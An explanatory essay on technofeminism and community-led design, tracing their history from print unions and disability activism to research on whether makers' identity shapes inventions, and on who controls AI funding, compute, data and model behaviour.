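# Technofeminism and community-led technology design: who gets to shape AI systems

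## What technofeminism and community-led design are, and where they came from

Technofeminism and community-led design are two traditions of thought about who should decide what a technology does. The people who pay for a technology and the people who build it usually decide. Writers and activists in both traditions hold that the people who live with the consequences should also help decide which problem the technology is for, how it works, and whether to build it at all.

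These people are the *affected community*, a wider group than the users. For example, a city might buy software to score applications for housing benefit. Officials use it and taxpayers fund it, but the applicants are the ones who keep or lose their homes, and most of them will never see the software.

Technofeminism is the study of how gender relations and technology shape each other. It takes its name from *TechnoFeminism* (2004), by the sociologist Judy Wajcman. Its intersectional forms also cover race and class. *Intersectionality* is the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for how forms of disadvantage such as sexism and racism combine into harms that neither explains alone. In community-led design, members of an affected community set a project's aims and keep control of it, and designers and engineers work for them. In AI, researchers usually speak of *participatory AI*, meaning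 development in which affected people can influence decisions about a system, beyond supplying data or testing it.

Technofeminism and community-led design have separate origins, both outside AI. Technofeminism grew out of studies of women, work and machines. Community-led design draws heavily on the work of Scandinavian trade unions and disability activists, who wanted a say in how technology was designed.

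### From the print shop to technofeminism

Feminist scholars of technology first studied why so few women became scientists and engineers. During the 1980s, according to Wajcman's *Feminist theories of technology* (2010), scholars turned to the machines themselves and the people who shaped them. Cynthia Cockburn, a British researcher and socialist, did some of the most influential of this work in the printing industry. Compositors, who set type in hot metal, were highly skilled, well organised and mostly men. Computerised photocomposition threatened them because it eliminated much of the manual work that had marked composing as a craft and a man's job. The compositors had always kept unskilled labourers out of the composing room, but according to *Gender and Technology*, a historical survey of the field, they now allied with the unskilled workers' union to keep women out.

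Cockburn went on to study computerised pattern-cutting in clothing firms, goods handling in mail-order warehouses and CT scanning in hospitals. In all three she found women operating the new machines, but she saw none managing, developing or maintaining the technology. Her fieldwork covered too few workplaces to establish how common this pattern was, but it offers an explanation: men had better access to tools; employers and unions defined work with those tools as skilled; and people then mistook that skill for a natural male trait.

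Feminists disagreed about how to respond to this. Liberal feminists saw technology as neutral equipment that men happened to control, so their remedy was to train and hire more women. Radical feminists thought Western technology was itself part of men's control over women and nature, and many of them opposed in-vitro fertilisation in the 1980s for that reason. Shulamith Firestone, by contrast, had hoped in 1970 that reproductive technology would free women from childbearing. Socialist feminists, including Cockburn and Wajcman, traced men's control of machines to the skilled trades of the Industrial Revolution. Wajcman later criticised her own side for being pessimistic about redesigning technology and for paying too little attention to what women did with it.

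Donna Haraway, a historian of science trained in biology, took a more hopeful view of technology. Her 1985 essay, now known as "A Cyborg Manifesto", used the cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine, to represent people whose identity does not depend on a natural border between man and woman or between human and machine. She criticised feminists who rejected technology as unnatural. In 1988 she added *situated knowledge*, the idea that all knowledge comes from a particular position and is more trustworthy when the knower states that position. The sociologist Dorothy Smith and the philosopher Sandra Harding developed a related idea, *standpoint theory*, which holds that people in subordinate positions can, through shared reflection, come to see some social facts better than those in power. Haraway's claim applies to everyone's knowledge, whereas standpoint theory gives some people a possible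 advantage, and a designer can accept either one without the other.

Cyberfeminists took Haraway's optimism further. In 1991 VNS Matrix, a collective of four artists in Adelaide, published a cyberfeminist manifesto, and the British theorist Sadie Plant independently began to use the same term. Plant argued that digital technology relies on intellect rather than physical strength and on networks rather than hierarchies, and therefore suits women. People could also choose their identities online. The movement resisted definition on principle, and at its first international meeting, in Kassel in 1997, participants listed a hundred things cyberfeminism was not. The label faded after the dot-com crash. Critics had already pointed out that going online took money. People also brought their offline gender relations with them. Wajcman observed that the virtual world Second Life, despite its anti-establishment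 reputation, had become a major source of pornography.

By the 1990s, feminists were so divided over technology that the media scholar Carol Stabile sorted their positions into "technophobia" and "technomania". She thought the two were equally problematic, according to the Times Higher Education review *Technophobes v. technomaniacs*.

In her 2004 book, Wajcman tried to find a position between the pessimists and the enthusiasts. She rejected *technological determinism*, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt. Both groups can make this mistake when they assume that technology alone will decide women's future. She also rejected *essentialism*, the belief that women have a fixed nature, whether as peaceable nurturers or as born networkers. She argued instead for *mutual shaping*, the idea that social relations influence how people design a technology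 and that the technology in turn changes those relations.

Wajcman argues against a fixed female nature largely from history and comparisons between countries. Machines, rather than fabrics, came to stand for "technology" only when engineering became a white, male, middle-class profession in the late nineteenth century. In Malaysia, women are well represented among computer science students. In the United States, she reported, women held 37 per cent of jobs in information technology, electronics and communications in 1993, but only 28 per cent by the early 2000s. A fixed female nature would not easily explain such differences between countries, or a fall of that size within a decade.

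Wajcman concluded that women must be "in the engine-rooms of technological production", both for fair hiring and because who is present affects what gets made. The designers of prototype smart homes of the period, for example, automated lighting and entertainment but took little interest in housework. She also conceded that nobody can always say in advance which features will make a system inclusive. This strengthens her case, because if a checklist were enough, a team of men could follow it. However, her remedy relied mainly on women as professionals and designers, and it left open what to do about people who will never work in the industry.

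### What the Scandinavian unions won

Trade unionists in Norway had been working on that problem, in their own terms, since 1970. At its annual meeting that year, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to investigate the computers that employers were bringing into its members' workplaces. From 1971 to 1973 it ran a project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had created the SIMULA programming languages with Ole-Johan Dahl. Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, called it the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without the employers. It gave the metalworkers textbooks, training courses and formal technology agreements, according to Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*. They could now bargain over a computer system using their own knowledge instead of depending on management's account of it.

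The Working Environment Act of 1977 gave Norwegian workers firmer rights. It required employers to keep workers informed about the systems used to plan and run their work, train them to use those systems, and let them take part in design. Accounts of the law's origins differ. The University of Oslo's *Participatory Design* (2022), a set of teaching slides, traces the participation rules in the present act to Nygaard's work with the unions, through earlier agreements between unions and employers. Bjerknes and Bratteteig attribute the 1977 act to an older programme that the national union and employers' federations ran together. Both may well have contributed.

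Two further projects extended the bargaining approach. In Sweden, the DEMOS researchers (1975–79) assumed that workers and employers have a permanent conflict of interest, so they drew up a model for negotiating over the introduction of computers. In Denmark, the DUE project (1977–80) built expertise within unions so that they could influence how employers used computer systems.

In bargaining, a union could object to a system, but it still had to choose from what the vendors sold. In 1981, the Nordic graphic workers' unions initiated UTOPIA, a project to design an alternative for newspaper page make-up and image processing. Five union members worked with computer scientists and social researchers in a laboratory. They first found that formal system descriptions were too abstract for the graphic workers to use, so they built mock-ups. *Co-operative Design*, a retrospective by project members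 Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, describes wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and menus on paper. With these, a graphic worker could act out laying out a page on a machine that did not exist yet and show the researchers where it got in the way, without having to put a craft skill into words.

The group produced a specification, and the Swedish company Liber developed a pilot system largely from it. The newspaper *Aftonbladet* used the image-processing part in production. Then Liber ran short of capital, and no commercial product followed. UTOPIA had given graphic workers the power to say what their tools should do, but not whether anyone would manufacture them. Bødker and colleagues count the knowledge and the method as the main results. About 50,000 union members received the project's final newsletter, and the design techniques spread well beyond newspapers.

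These projects gave rise to *participatory design*, in which future users share in design decisions. The practice spread more widely than its political aims. In 2000, when Swedish unions were much weaker than in 1981, Bødker and colleagues wrote that they had become "more of designers than of politicians". Bjerknes and Bratteteig had judged earlier that user participation did little for democracy in working life at large, even where it may have strengthened workers' control over their own jobs.

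### Disability activism and community control

Disability activists came to a similar demand from a different starting point. In the 1980s and 1990s they popularised the slogan "nothing about us without us", as Costanza-Chock (2020) notes in *Design Practices*. The slogan accompanied a change in how disability was understood. In the medical model, disability is an impairment in a person's body that technology should repair. In social models, which Parvin (2023) sets out in *Just Design*, disability arises from a mismatch between bodies and the world that other people have built. An engineer who follows the medical model might try to get a wheelchair user walking, while one who follows a social model would look at the stairs, an obstacle wheelchair users know well.

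Some designers have tried to acquire that knowledge by simulating disability, spending time in a wheelchair themselves. Costanza-Chock cites a meta-analysis that discredited such simulations. Beginners lack the skills that disabled people have developed, so they underestimate what disabled people can do.

Through protest, lawsuits and lobbying, disability activists also secured the Americans with Disabilities Act and accessibility standards for buildings, broadcasting and the web. These rules bind even companies that never consulted the activists. The metalworkers had gained their rights as employees of particular firms, but accessibility rules protect people who have no contract with the designer, as is the case for most people affected by an AI system.

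Other community-led work has no feminist origin either. From the 1960s, the appropriate technology movement promoted cheap, small-scale tools that local people could govern and repair, as an alternative to the megaprojects of both Cold War powers. The movement drew on the ideas of the economist E. F. Schumacher.

### Where the lines met

Feminism and participatory design first met in a dispute about the printing trade. The compositors Cockburn studied and the graphic workers in the UTOPIA project both belonged to that trade. Newspapers also employed typists, mostly women, who keyed in the text that journalists had written on typewriters. That job would disappear once journalists had their own computers. In 1983, two researchers proposed that the typists take over some of the graphic workers' tasks, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little trace of the idea in the work agreements that UTOPIA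 approved. They concluded that the project had supported one group of skilled workers at the expense of women and unskilled men. Everyone who took part in UTOPIA had done so in good faith, but the typists were not included.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig had worked on an alternative, the Florence project (1984–87), with nurses in Norwegian hospitals. The nurses helped design a system around their own professional language, and one hospital kept using the pilot version after the project ended. According to *Gender and Technology*, it was the only early participatory design project whose main users were women. The project's researchers nonetheless argued that a project built around a single profession could not claim to make a whole workplace democratic.

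Others looked for ways women could prepare before meeting with engineers. Marja Vehviläinen ran study circles in which women office workers worked out among themselves what they needed from a computer system. Eileen Green, Jenny Owen and Den Pain used the same method with library assistants, whose reports then informed the specification. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman took from Haraway the point that every design reflects a particular point of view, and asked designers to say what position they were designing from and who else had contributed.

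Shaowen Bardzell gave this meeting point a name in 2010, in a paper that proposed a *feminist human-computer interaction*. (Human-computer interaction, or HCI, is the study of how people use computers and how to design for them.) Bardzell objected to designing for a "genderless user", and suggested six qualities that a designer should aim for:

- *pluralism*: resisting a single universal solution, such as the Western washing machine that damaged Indian clothes;
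- *participation*: bringing users into the design process, alongside ordinary usability testing;
- *advocacy*: working for change without imposing the designer's own values on users;
- *ecology*: attending to a product's effects on the wider social and natural world;
- *embodiment*: designing for whole people, with emotions and bodies;
- *self-disclosure*: letting users see, and correct, what a system assumes about them.

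Many people read the proposal, but few put it into practice. In 2020, Shruthi Sai Chivukula and Colin Gray examined 70 papers that cited it and found that most engaged with it only superficially. There are still substantial examples, such as the Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site that its community, mostly women, designed and built.

Some feminists in the field doubt that designing for women is the right aim. *Gender and Technology* quotes Toni Robertson, who worries that designing for any particular group will reinforce the differences that feminists wanted to weaken. She would rather build systems flexible enough for people to adapt. Her objection is Wajcman's argument against essentialism, applied to feminist design. It has some force against a product "for women", but rather less against letting women decide what the flexible parts should be.

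*Design justice* is a framework and a network of practitioners. Its supporters ask who takes part in design, who benefits and who is harmed, and they favour projects led by communities over projects in which communities only take part. In Costanza-Chock's example of a project on gentrification, a conventional participatory team might bring tenants, landlords, developers and city officials together as stakeholders. A design justice team might interview all of them, but would then take direction from organisations that represent the tenants facing displacement. Design justice draws openly on the disability movement and Black feminism. It also raises the question of who may speak for a community, which the unions had partly solved with elections. Costanza-Chock proposes working through existing community organisations that are strongly accountable to their members, but this helps only where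 such organisations exist. *Data feminism* is a related set of principles, by Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, for examining and challenging unequal power in work with data.

### The stages of an AI system

Applying these ideas to AI requires knowing when people make decisions about a system. The stages of a system are usually called the *AI lifecycle*, and the housing software illustrates them. First, someone chooses the problem. The city might want to detect fraud, for example, when it could have looked for eligible people who never apply. Next, someone chooses the data, perhaps old case files. This stage often includes *data annotation*, in which people label examples used to train or test the system. If the labels record which past applicants officials suspected, the system will learn those suspicions. In training, developers adjust a model until its outputs fit the examples or score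 well on a measure that someone has chosen. In evaluation, they test the model and decide how many errors, and which kinds, are acceptable. In deployment, the city uses the system on real applicants. Oversight follows and includes monitoring, appeals, repairs and, if necessary, withdrawal.

In practice, teams go back and forth between these stages, and one organisation seldom controls them all. Many systems are now built on a *general-purpose model*, a large AI model that one company trains and others adapt to many uses. If the city builds its software on such a model, applicants might persuade the council to change the scoring rules, but the company that trained the model settled much of the model's behaviour before the council became a customer. UTOPIA's graphic workers joined when their machine was still a cardboard mock-up, while a housing applicant typically first encounters the system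 on receiving a refusal.

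## How designers' assumptions become part of a technology

Dozens of people may have made decisions about the software used to reject a housing applicant, and few of them had that applicant in mind. Wajcman argues that technology and society shape each other at every stage of a product's life, including after people start using it.

An invented example makes the steps easier to see. Suppose a company sets out to make a fitness watch.

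- *Choice of problem.* The founders are runners, so the watch will measure running. They could have chosen to track the symptoms of menopause.
- *Imagined user.* The designers picture someone like themselves, who exercises alone and with both arms free.
- *Categories and defaults.* They define a step as a swing of the arm, and they give every new user an average man's stride until the user changes it.
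- *Tests.* Employees try the watch on their lunchtime runs, and it counts correctly.
- *Marketing.* The advertisements show runners, and shops put the watch beside the running shoes.
- *Use.* A mother walks for an hour with a pram, and the watch counts almost nothing because her hands were on the handle. She can strap it to her ankle or stop wearing it.

Nobody at the company meant to leave her out. But if she gives up, the company's records will show few customers like her, and its managers may conclude that new mothers don't care about fitness. They will then design the next model for runners too. The founders' habits influenced the watch, which in turn affects who appears in the records, so the records seem to confirm the founders' picture of who exercises.

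Users matter in Wajcman's account because without them mutual shaping would become the determinism she rejects. People reinterpret the things they buy and use them in ways nobody planned. But she regards the design process as decisive, and she thinks women's ability to turn a product to their own advantage depends on their economic and social circumstances. A benefit claimant cannot reject the scoring software the way the mother with the pram can return the watch to the shop.

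### Typesetting keyboards

The dispute over computers that Cockburn studied in the printing trade was the latest of several about keyboards. By the 1840s, mechanical presses could print faster than compositors could set type by hand. *The Gender of the Machine* (Jarrige, 2007) describes the first typesetting machine that workshops seriously tried, the pianotype, which Arthur Young and Adrien Delcambre patented in London in 1840. The operator pressed piano-like keys, and pieces of type dropped from tubes into a line. Neither inventor was a printer, and they did not expect the operator to be one. Delcambre's company promised that a worker "almost without training" could set type as reliably as an experienced compositor, and five to eight times faster. This would let employers hire women, whom they paid much less.

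Compositors in England and France resisted the pianotype, partly by insisting that typesetting was a man's trade, and Jarrige attributes the machine's failure to the negotiations that followed. Cost probably mattered as well. Critics complained that the machine was expensive and hard to handle, and Delcambre's own print shop in Paris closed in 1847 after losing about 60,000 francs.

After printing, somebody had to put the type back in its compartments, a tedious job called "dissing". On some later machines, employers gave this job to girls and boys. A Sheffield printer thought in 1893 that "a man's brain would greatly deteriorate" if he did it day after day, according to Cockburn's book *Brothers* (1983), which Whiki's *Cockburn 1983* quotes at length. The Linotype, which spread during the 1890s, eliminated dissing and with it one of the ways employers had brought in cheaper workers. Compositors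 took over the new machine and kept women off it. Its 90 keys were arranged very differently from a typewriter's, so a trained typist could not use it right away.

The typewriter, meanwhile, had come to be seen as women's equipment. Archives Hub's *Typewriters and Office Machines* quotes an 1888 manual that described it as "especially adapted to female fingers". Events in Edinburgh suggest that this view had little to do with women's fingers. Employers there had trained women to replace striking compositors in 1872, and women later did much of the work on the Monotype, a typesetting machine with a typewriter-style keyboard. The men campaigned to get rid of them. In 1910, 300 women signed a memorial to the employers pointing out that they had proved entirely competent. The employers nonetheless agreed to take on no new female learners for six years and to have men operate all newly installed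 keyboards, although the machine itself had not changed.

With computerised photocomposition, the typewriter layout replaced the Linotype's. Manufacturers could have kept the old layout available. One of them, Linotype-Paul, made a board with it, and operators could have been allowed to pick a layout at the start of each shift. But Cockburn found that most manufacturers and employers thought it "economically and politically important" to get rid of the old layout. Compositors had to retrain on a small plastic keyboard, and they felt they were now doing "a woman's job".

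This case is good evidence that a social aim can settle a technical detail, because somebody had built an alternative. It is much weaker evidence that the designers' sex made the difference, since the compositors who lost their layout were also men. Employers of either sex would have had a reason to prefer the typewriter keyboard, because it weakened a well-paid craft's control over the work.

### The microwave oven

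In *Gender and Technology in the Making* (1993), Cockburn and Susan Ormrod later traced the microwave oven from the design office to the factory, the shops and the household. According to the Business History Conference, they examined which jobs men and women did, what knowledge each contributed, and how unequally people valued it. Men worked as managers, engineers, designers and repairers. Women contributed knowledge of home economics, and employers valued them as friendly sales assistants who would not be "over-awing" female customers with technology, as Cockburn put it in a phrase quoted by Vice.

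Developing a microwave oven takes knowledge of both engineering and cooking. An engineer can build a device that heats food, but someone still has to find out how to cook a meal in it.

In Cockburn and Ormrod's account, the microwave oven's social standing changed as it became common, and it "fell" into a more feminine sphere along with the washing machine and the tumble dryer. Scholars use the term *genderscript* for the expectations that come with an appliance about who should operate it. Wajcman uses the concept to explain why the economist Avner Offer found no direct link between time-saving appliances and the time people spend on housework. Offer had allowed for rising standards of cleanliness, but Wajcman thinks he overlooked what housework means to people. In her view, doing it daily remains central to being a wife and mother, and a faster oven doesn't change that expectation.

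Even so, not all users follow the script. The British Society of Gerontology's *New tricks* describes a study of older women's kitchens in which only three participants had never owned a microwave. One, aged 90, was content to sit and wait for her meal. Another, aged 95, had very poor sight and could not see the buttons. The third was afraid of the rays. All three would look the same in sales figures, but a better control panel might have persuaded only the woman who could not see the buttons.

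Wajcman cites the microwave research, among other studies, as a clear demonstration that women's exclusion from engineering profoundly influences design. The research is persuasive about who did which job and how people came to see the product. It is less conclusive about the effect on design, because there was no microwave oven designed by a team of women for comparison.

### The airport body scanner

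A body scanner shows how an assumption can become part of a machine. Sasha Costanza-Chock opens *Design Justice* (2020) with a security check at Detroit's airport in June 2017. Costanza-Chock is trans and nonbinary, meaning that their gender differs from the sex recorded at birth and is not simply male or female.

Before each scan, the interface prompted the operator to press a blue button for Male or a pink one for Female. The operator chose based only on the traveller's appearance, and usually chose Female for Costanza-Chock. The machine then mapped the contours of the body, and its software compared them with a statistical norm for the selected sex. Wherever the two differed enough, a yellow patch appeared on a body outline on the screen. The patch appeared over Costanza-Chock's groin when the operator selected Female and would have appeared over the chest if the operator had selected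 Male, so either choice would have triggered an alert.

The alarm led to a hand search. The security agency required an officer "of the same gender as you present yourself" to carry it out, which again assumed that a passenger's gender would be obvious. A male officer called out "I'll do it!" The woman running the scanner stopped him and asked what Costanza-Chock preferred, while other passengers looked on. She then did the search, and Costanza-Chock went on to the gate.

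All of this could happen without any hostility from the operator. Costanza-Chock finds the same assumption, that there are two sexes with two kinds of body, in the buttons, the body-shape data, the risk algorithm and the search rule. Adding a third button would achieve little by itself, because the software would need a norm to apply when an operator pressed it, and the officers would still need to know who should do the search. Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem if all the testers had bodies close to one of the two norms.

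Other travellers set off alarms or are searched for reasons unrelated to the buttons. Costanza-Chock lists Black women, whose hair officers often search; Sikh men and Muslim women who cover their heads; and disabled people with prostheses or medical devices. One traveller's story shows how a person can fail the check whichever button the operator presses, but it cannot establish how often each group is stopped.

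### Where a designer stands

Many people were involved in making and using that scanner, including the manufacturer, its subcontractors, the workers who labelled its data, the agency and the operator. Each could say with some justification that the problem arose elsewhere. Suchman, the anthropologist who brought Haraway's ideas into design, had seen this while working for twenty years at a multinational technology company. *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (Suchman, 2000) describes three positions that designers can take towards what they make.

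Designers who take the *view from nowhere* treat their professional training as sufficient and users as interchangeable. This suits a company that wants to sell the same product everywhere. Each department finishes its part and hands it to the next, so when something goes wrong it is hard to find anyone who was responsible.

*Detached intimacy* describes designers who are deeply involved with their colleagues, profession and employer, but cut off from outsiders who might seriously challenge their work. They may be very conscientious by the standards they share. Suchman criticizes them for giving up responsibility to their employer. Asking such a team to try harder would not help much, because it lacks criticism from outside.

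Suchman prefers *located accountability*, which starts from Haraway's idea of situated knowledge. Designers see from a particular place, so they are answerable for what they build from there. In practice, they would spend time where people will use the system and find out whose work keeps it going, including work that managers overlook. They would fit new tools in among the old ones and accept that they cannot control everything that happens to the product afterwards.

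Lawyers at a large law firm told Suchman and her colleagues that the staff who coded legal documents for a database did mindless work, well suited to automation or outsourcing. The lawyers seldom visited the floor where those staff sat. When the researchers went there, they found people making careful judgements about thousands of documents. So they began working with the coders and their supervisor to design a tool that would automate the tedious parts and leave the judgement to people.

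Then the firm's director of technology told the researchers that senior managers were considering sending the coding to the Philippines, and asked them not to tell the supervisor. They did not tell her, but they went over their progress report with her before presenting it, and in the presentation they stressed how much skill the coding required. The tool never got beyond a prototype. The coders cut costs on their own initiative by entering codes directly into the database, and they successfully disputed outside firms' claims that they could do accurate work for much less money. When the project ended, the coders' jobs seemed safe for the time being.

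Suchman's candid account shows a limit to her proposal. The researchers knew which workers could lose their jobs and felt responsible to them, but the firm's managers set the terms of the researchers' access. A designer's good intentions gave the coders an advocate but no right to know what their managers were planning.

### Do different makers make different things?

None of these cases can establish that other makers would have produced something different. That would require a comparison, as well as separating three explanations that people often confuse. The makers' *identity* may matter, because people tend to notice problems that they or those close to them have had. Their *incentives* may matter, because makers of any background have reason to build what customers, employers or funders will pay for. Or the problem may be their *data*, in which case a more varied team using the same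 data would repeat the same mistakes. These explanations call for different remedies, since hiring more women will not by itself repair a biased dataset.

The best-known evidence on whether inventors' identity affects what they invent comes from medicine. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analysed the text of all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 through 2010 and found that all-female teams of inventors were 35 per cent more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. *Female Inventors and Inventions* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2019), an earlier working paper, explains the method. The researchers inferred each inventor's gender from the name and used a US National Library of Medicine indexing program to label patents that dealt with female or male bodies and diseases. They analysed the two labels separately because women might simply have been doing more applied research,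 which would mention patients of both sexes more often.

In The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, Koning estimates that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more women-focused inventions over the period, an increase of 12 per cent. Those two figures imply that about one patent in eight was women-focused. The share for all-female teams was 35 per cent higher, or about one in six, so most of their inventions were not women-focused. Koning also reports that the difference persists within narrow disease areas such as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder, so it does not arise only because women choose gynaecology.

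Employers might assign women to women's health, in which case the pattern would reflect a division of labour more than the inventors' own ideas. *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2020) compared research areas while adjusting for differences between diseases, technologies and years. When the share of female inventors in an area was 10 percentage points higher, the share of women-focused patents was 1.2 points higher, but only for teams that women led. More women in supporting roles made no difference. This fits the idea that women in charge choose different problems, although companies may also pick women to lead such projects. Either way, the finding offers little support for the idea that a company can change its products by hiring women at junior levels.

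Because many patents never become products, *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2023) examined things people had used or bought, including 3,380 phone apps from start-ups with venture capital. Women accounted for 54 per cent of the time people spent on these apps, and their share was 9.2 percentage points higher when the founders were all women than when they were all men. For packaged consumer goods, start-ups founded by women made a 4.7-point higher share of their sales to households headed by women. The equivalent figure for patent inventors at established manufacturers was 2.7 points, perhaps because founders set a company's direction and inventors carry it out. Similarly, entrepreneurs from richer families tended to work in industries that sell to richer customers.

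These founders may each have chosen the market they understood best because it would earn them the most. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel tested this in *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (2025), using near-random differences in who studied together in Finland. Entrepreneurs who had studied with more people from lower-income families were more likely to start firms selling necessities, but this exposure did not raise their earnings. Having more female classmates led to more business aimed at women. The effects were largest among men and people from high-income families, the groups already favoured in innovation careers. Differences in college peers explained about a quarter of the match between inventors' and customers' gender.

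Universities provide a similar result on a larger scale. Between 1960 and 1990, 76 all-male American universities began to admit women. Truffa and Wong (2025), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, estimate that this raised the number of gender-related research publications by 44 per cent. Some of the increase came from new researchers, but much of it came from men already on the staff who changed their topics. The study identified gender-related work by keywords in titles and abstracts (American Economic Association, *Diversity and scientific focus*, 2025), so the figure measures attention to gender, not whether women benefited. Still, contact with women, and not only a researcher's own identity, seems to have influenced what was studied. This modestly supports putting designers in regular contact with the people their work affects, and it weakens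 any claim that only members of a group can work on its problems.

Incentives still matter. Across American industry, Einiö and colleagues found that female inventors' tendency to work in industries with more female customers hardly changed between 1984 and 2014. In the life sciences, however, Koning and colleagues found that the equivalent tendency weakened over time, possibly because funders paid for more research into women's health. If so, the funding changed what male inventors worked on.

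The clearest test of the data explanation is an experiment with AI engineers. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, gave about 400 of them the same assignment: to write a program that predicts a person's maths score from the biographical details on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 people who had taken a standardised test, so the researchers knew the true scores. Most of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a university, and the others were freelancers. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

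- The first group trained its programs on a biased sample of people.
- The second trained on a sample without that bias.
- The third had the biased sample and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth had the biased sample, the reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting for such samples.

Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for good performance. They compared 8.2 million predictions with the true scores, and checked whether a prediction changed when they altered only the candidate's gender.

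Most of the bias came from the biased data. About a third of the benefit of better data was indirect, because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to the rewards. Reminders made the programs more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

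Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. Only about 5 per cent of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference for those groups. In the experiment, two men's errors were more likely to coincide than a man's and a woman's. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore worked better than averaging two men's, even though neither engineer was less biased than the other.

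The patent research and this experiment concern different decisions, so their findings about identity need not conflict. Inventors who lead a team have some say over which problem it tackles. In the experiment, the researchers gave the engineers their problem, their data and their measure of success. The engineers could not look for a better sample, or question whether an employer should be predicting maths ability from a job application at all. *Biased Programmers?* (2020), a conference abstract of the experiment, calls the biased sample a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who match common expectations about who is good at maths. In a real company, somebody would have chosen that dataset before the engineers started work.

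## Who makes the decisions about AI systems today

Before a council builds housing software on a general-purpose model, a company has already raised money for the model, obtained the computing power to train it, chosen a line of research, collected data, decided how the model should behave and released it. Each of these decisions limits what the council can change, and people applying for housing can change even less.

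### Money and computing power

Much of the money comes from venture capital, which investors put into young private companies in return for part ownership. In 2025, AI firms received 61 per cent of all venture capital worldwide, or $258.7 billion, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Firms based in the United States received about 75 per cent of the AI money, those in the European Union 6 per cent, and those in China and the United Kingdom 5 per cent each. The five largest deals made up about a quarter of the total. Deals grew again in the first half of 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, and Anthropic raised $30 billion and then $65 billion, according to GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records thanks to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

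These figures leave out government spending and what public companies invest in their own AI, so they probably understate China's position.

Few of the people who decide where venture capital goes are women. At US venture firms managing at least $50 million, women make up 18 per cent of partners, principals and managing directors, according to the news site Refresh Miami, which used data from the research company PitchBook.

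Figures for female founders need careful reading because PitchBook calls a start-up female-founded if at least one founder was a woman, even if she has since left. By that definition, female-founded companies received a record 27.7 per cent of US venture money in 2025. Hinchliffe (2026), in *A record year for female founders wasn't quite what it seemed*, traces the record to two AI companies. One is Anthropic, which Daniela Amodei co-founded and helps to lead. The other is Scale AI, whose co-founder Lucy Guo left in 2018. Without those two, the share would have been about 18 per cent.

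Companies founded only by women received 1.1 per cent of investment, down from 2.1 per cent in 2024. Their average deal was worth about $4 million, compared with $19 million for all-male teams. Some of this gap may be due to industry, because female-founded start-ups are more common in consumer goods and the life sciences, while the largest deals were in AI. The totals do not show how investors would treat two companies that differed only in their founders' gender.

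AI companies spend much of this money on computing power, which comes from very few suppliers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. A community that wanted its own large model would need a financial backer, as UTOPIA did, and far more money.

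### Research and training data

Companies also set most of the research agenda for large models. In 2025, industry produced 87 of the 95 models that the research group Epoch AI considered notable, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Organisations in the United States contributed to 50 of the models and those in China to 30, but China publishes the most AI research and received about 74 per cent of the AI patents granted in 2024. Epoch AI picks models by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or citations, so its list poorly represents the small tools that community groups tend to make.

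The same companies choose the training data and now disclose less about it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training datasets for several of their largest models. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. An applicant who suspects that a model was trained on skewed housing records usually has no way to check.

AI models learn from the work of data workers, who label images, write sample answers and grade model output. These workers get closer to the model than almost any other outsiders, but they mostly apply categories that a client has already written. In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada analyzed 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews from annotation platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They found that the instructions reflected the clients' worldview,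 and that workers who badly needed the income tended to follow them. For example, if a form offers only two genders, a worker who thinks that is wrong still has to pick one to get paid.

Miceli also leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that began publishing in 2024. Its researchers are data workers in several countries, who investigate their own workplaces and choose how to present their findings. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, who had moderated content in Nairobi, wrote about colleagues whose work had left them with mental health problems and drug dependency. The contributors are not a random sample, so the project cannot establish how common such experiences are. Their work shows that data workers can analyse the systems they work on, which their usual tasks give them no opportunity to do. A few small projects pay participants to decide together how to label data.

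Most governments offer data workers little protection. In the foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues), the philanthropist Vilas Dhar describes a person who is paid per task to label tumour images, monitored by software, and "ranked by a system they cannot see". Of the 135 countries in the index, only 39 have any policy framework for protecting workers from the effects of AI.

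### Behaviour and release

Developers decide how their models should behave. OpenAI sets this out in a "Model Spec" and Anthropic in a "constitution". Both companies have consulted outsiders about these rules, but they decide what to adopt. Developers also decide who may use a model and on what terms. Customers got access to 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer can change or withdraw such a model for everyone at once. Other developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it has learned, so anyone with enough computing power can adapt it.

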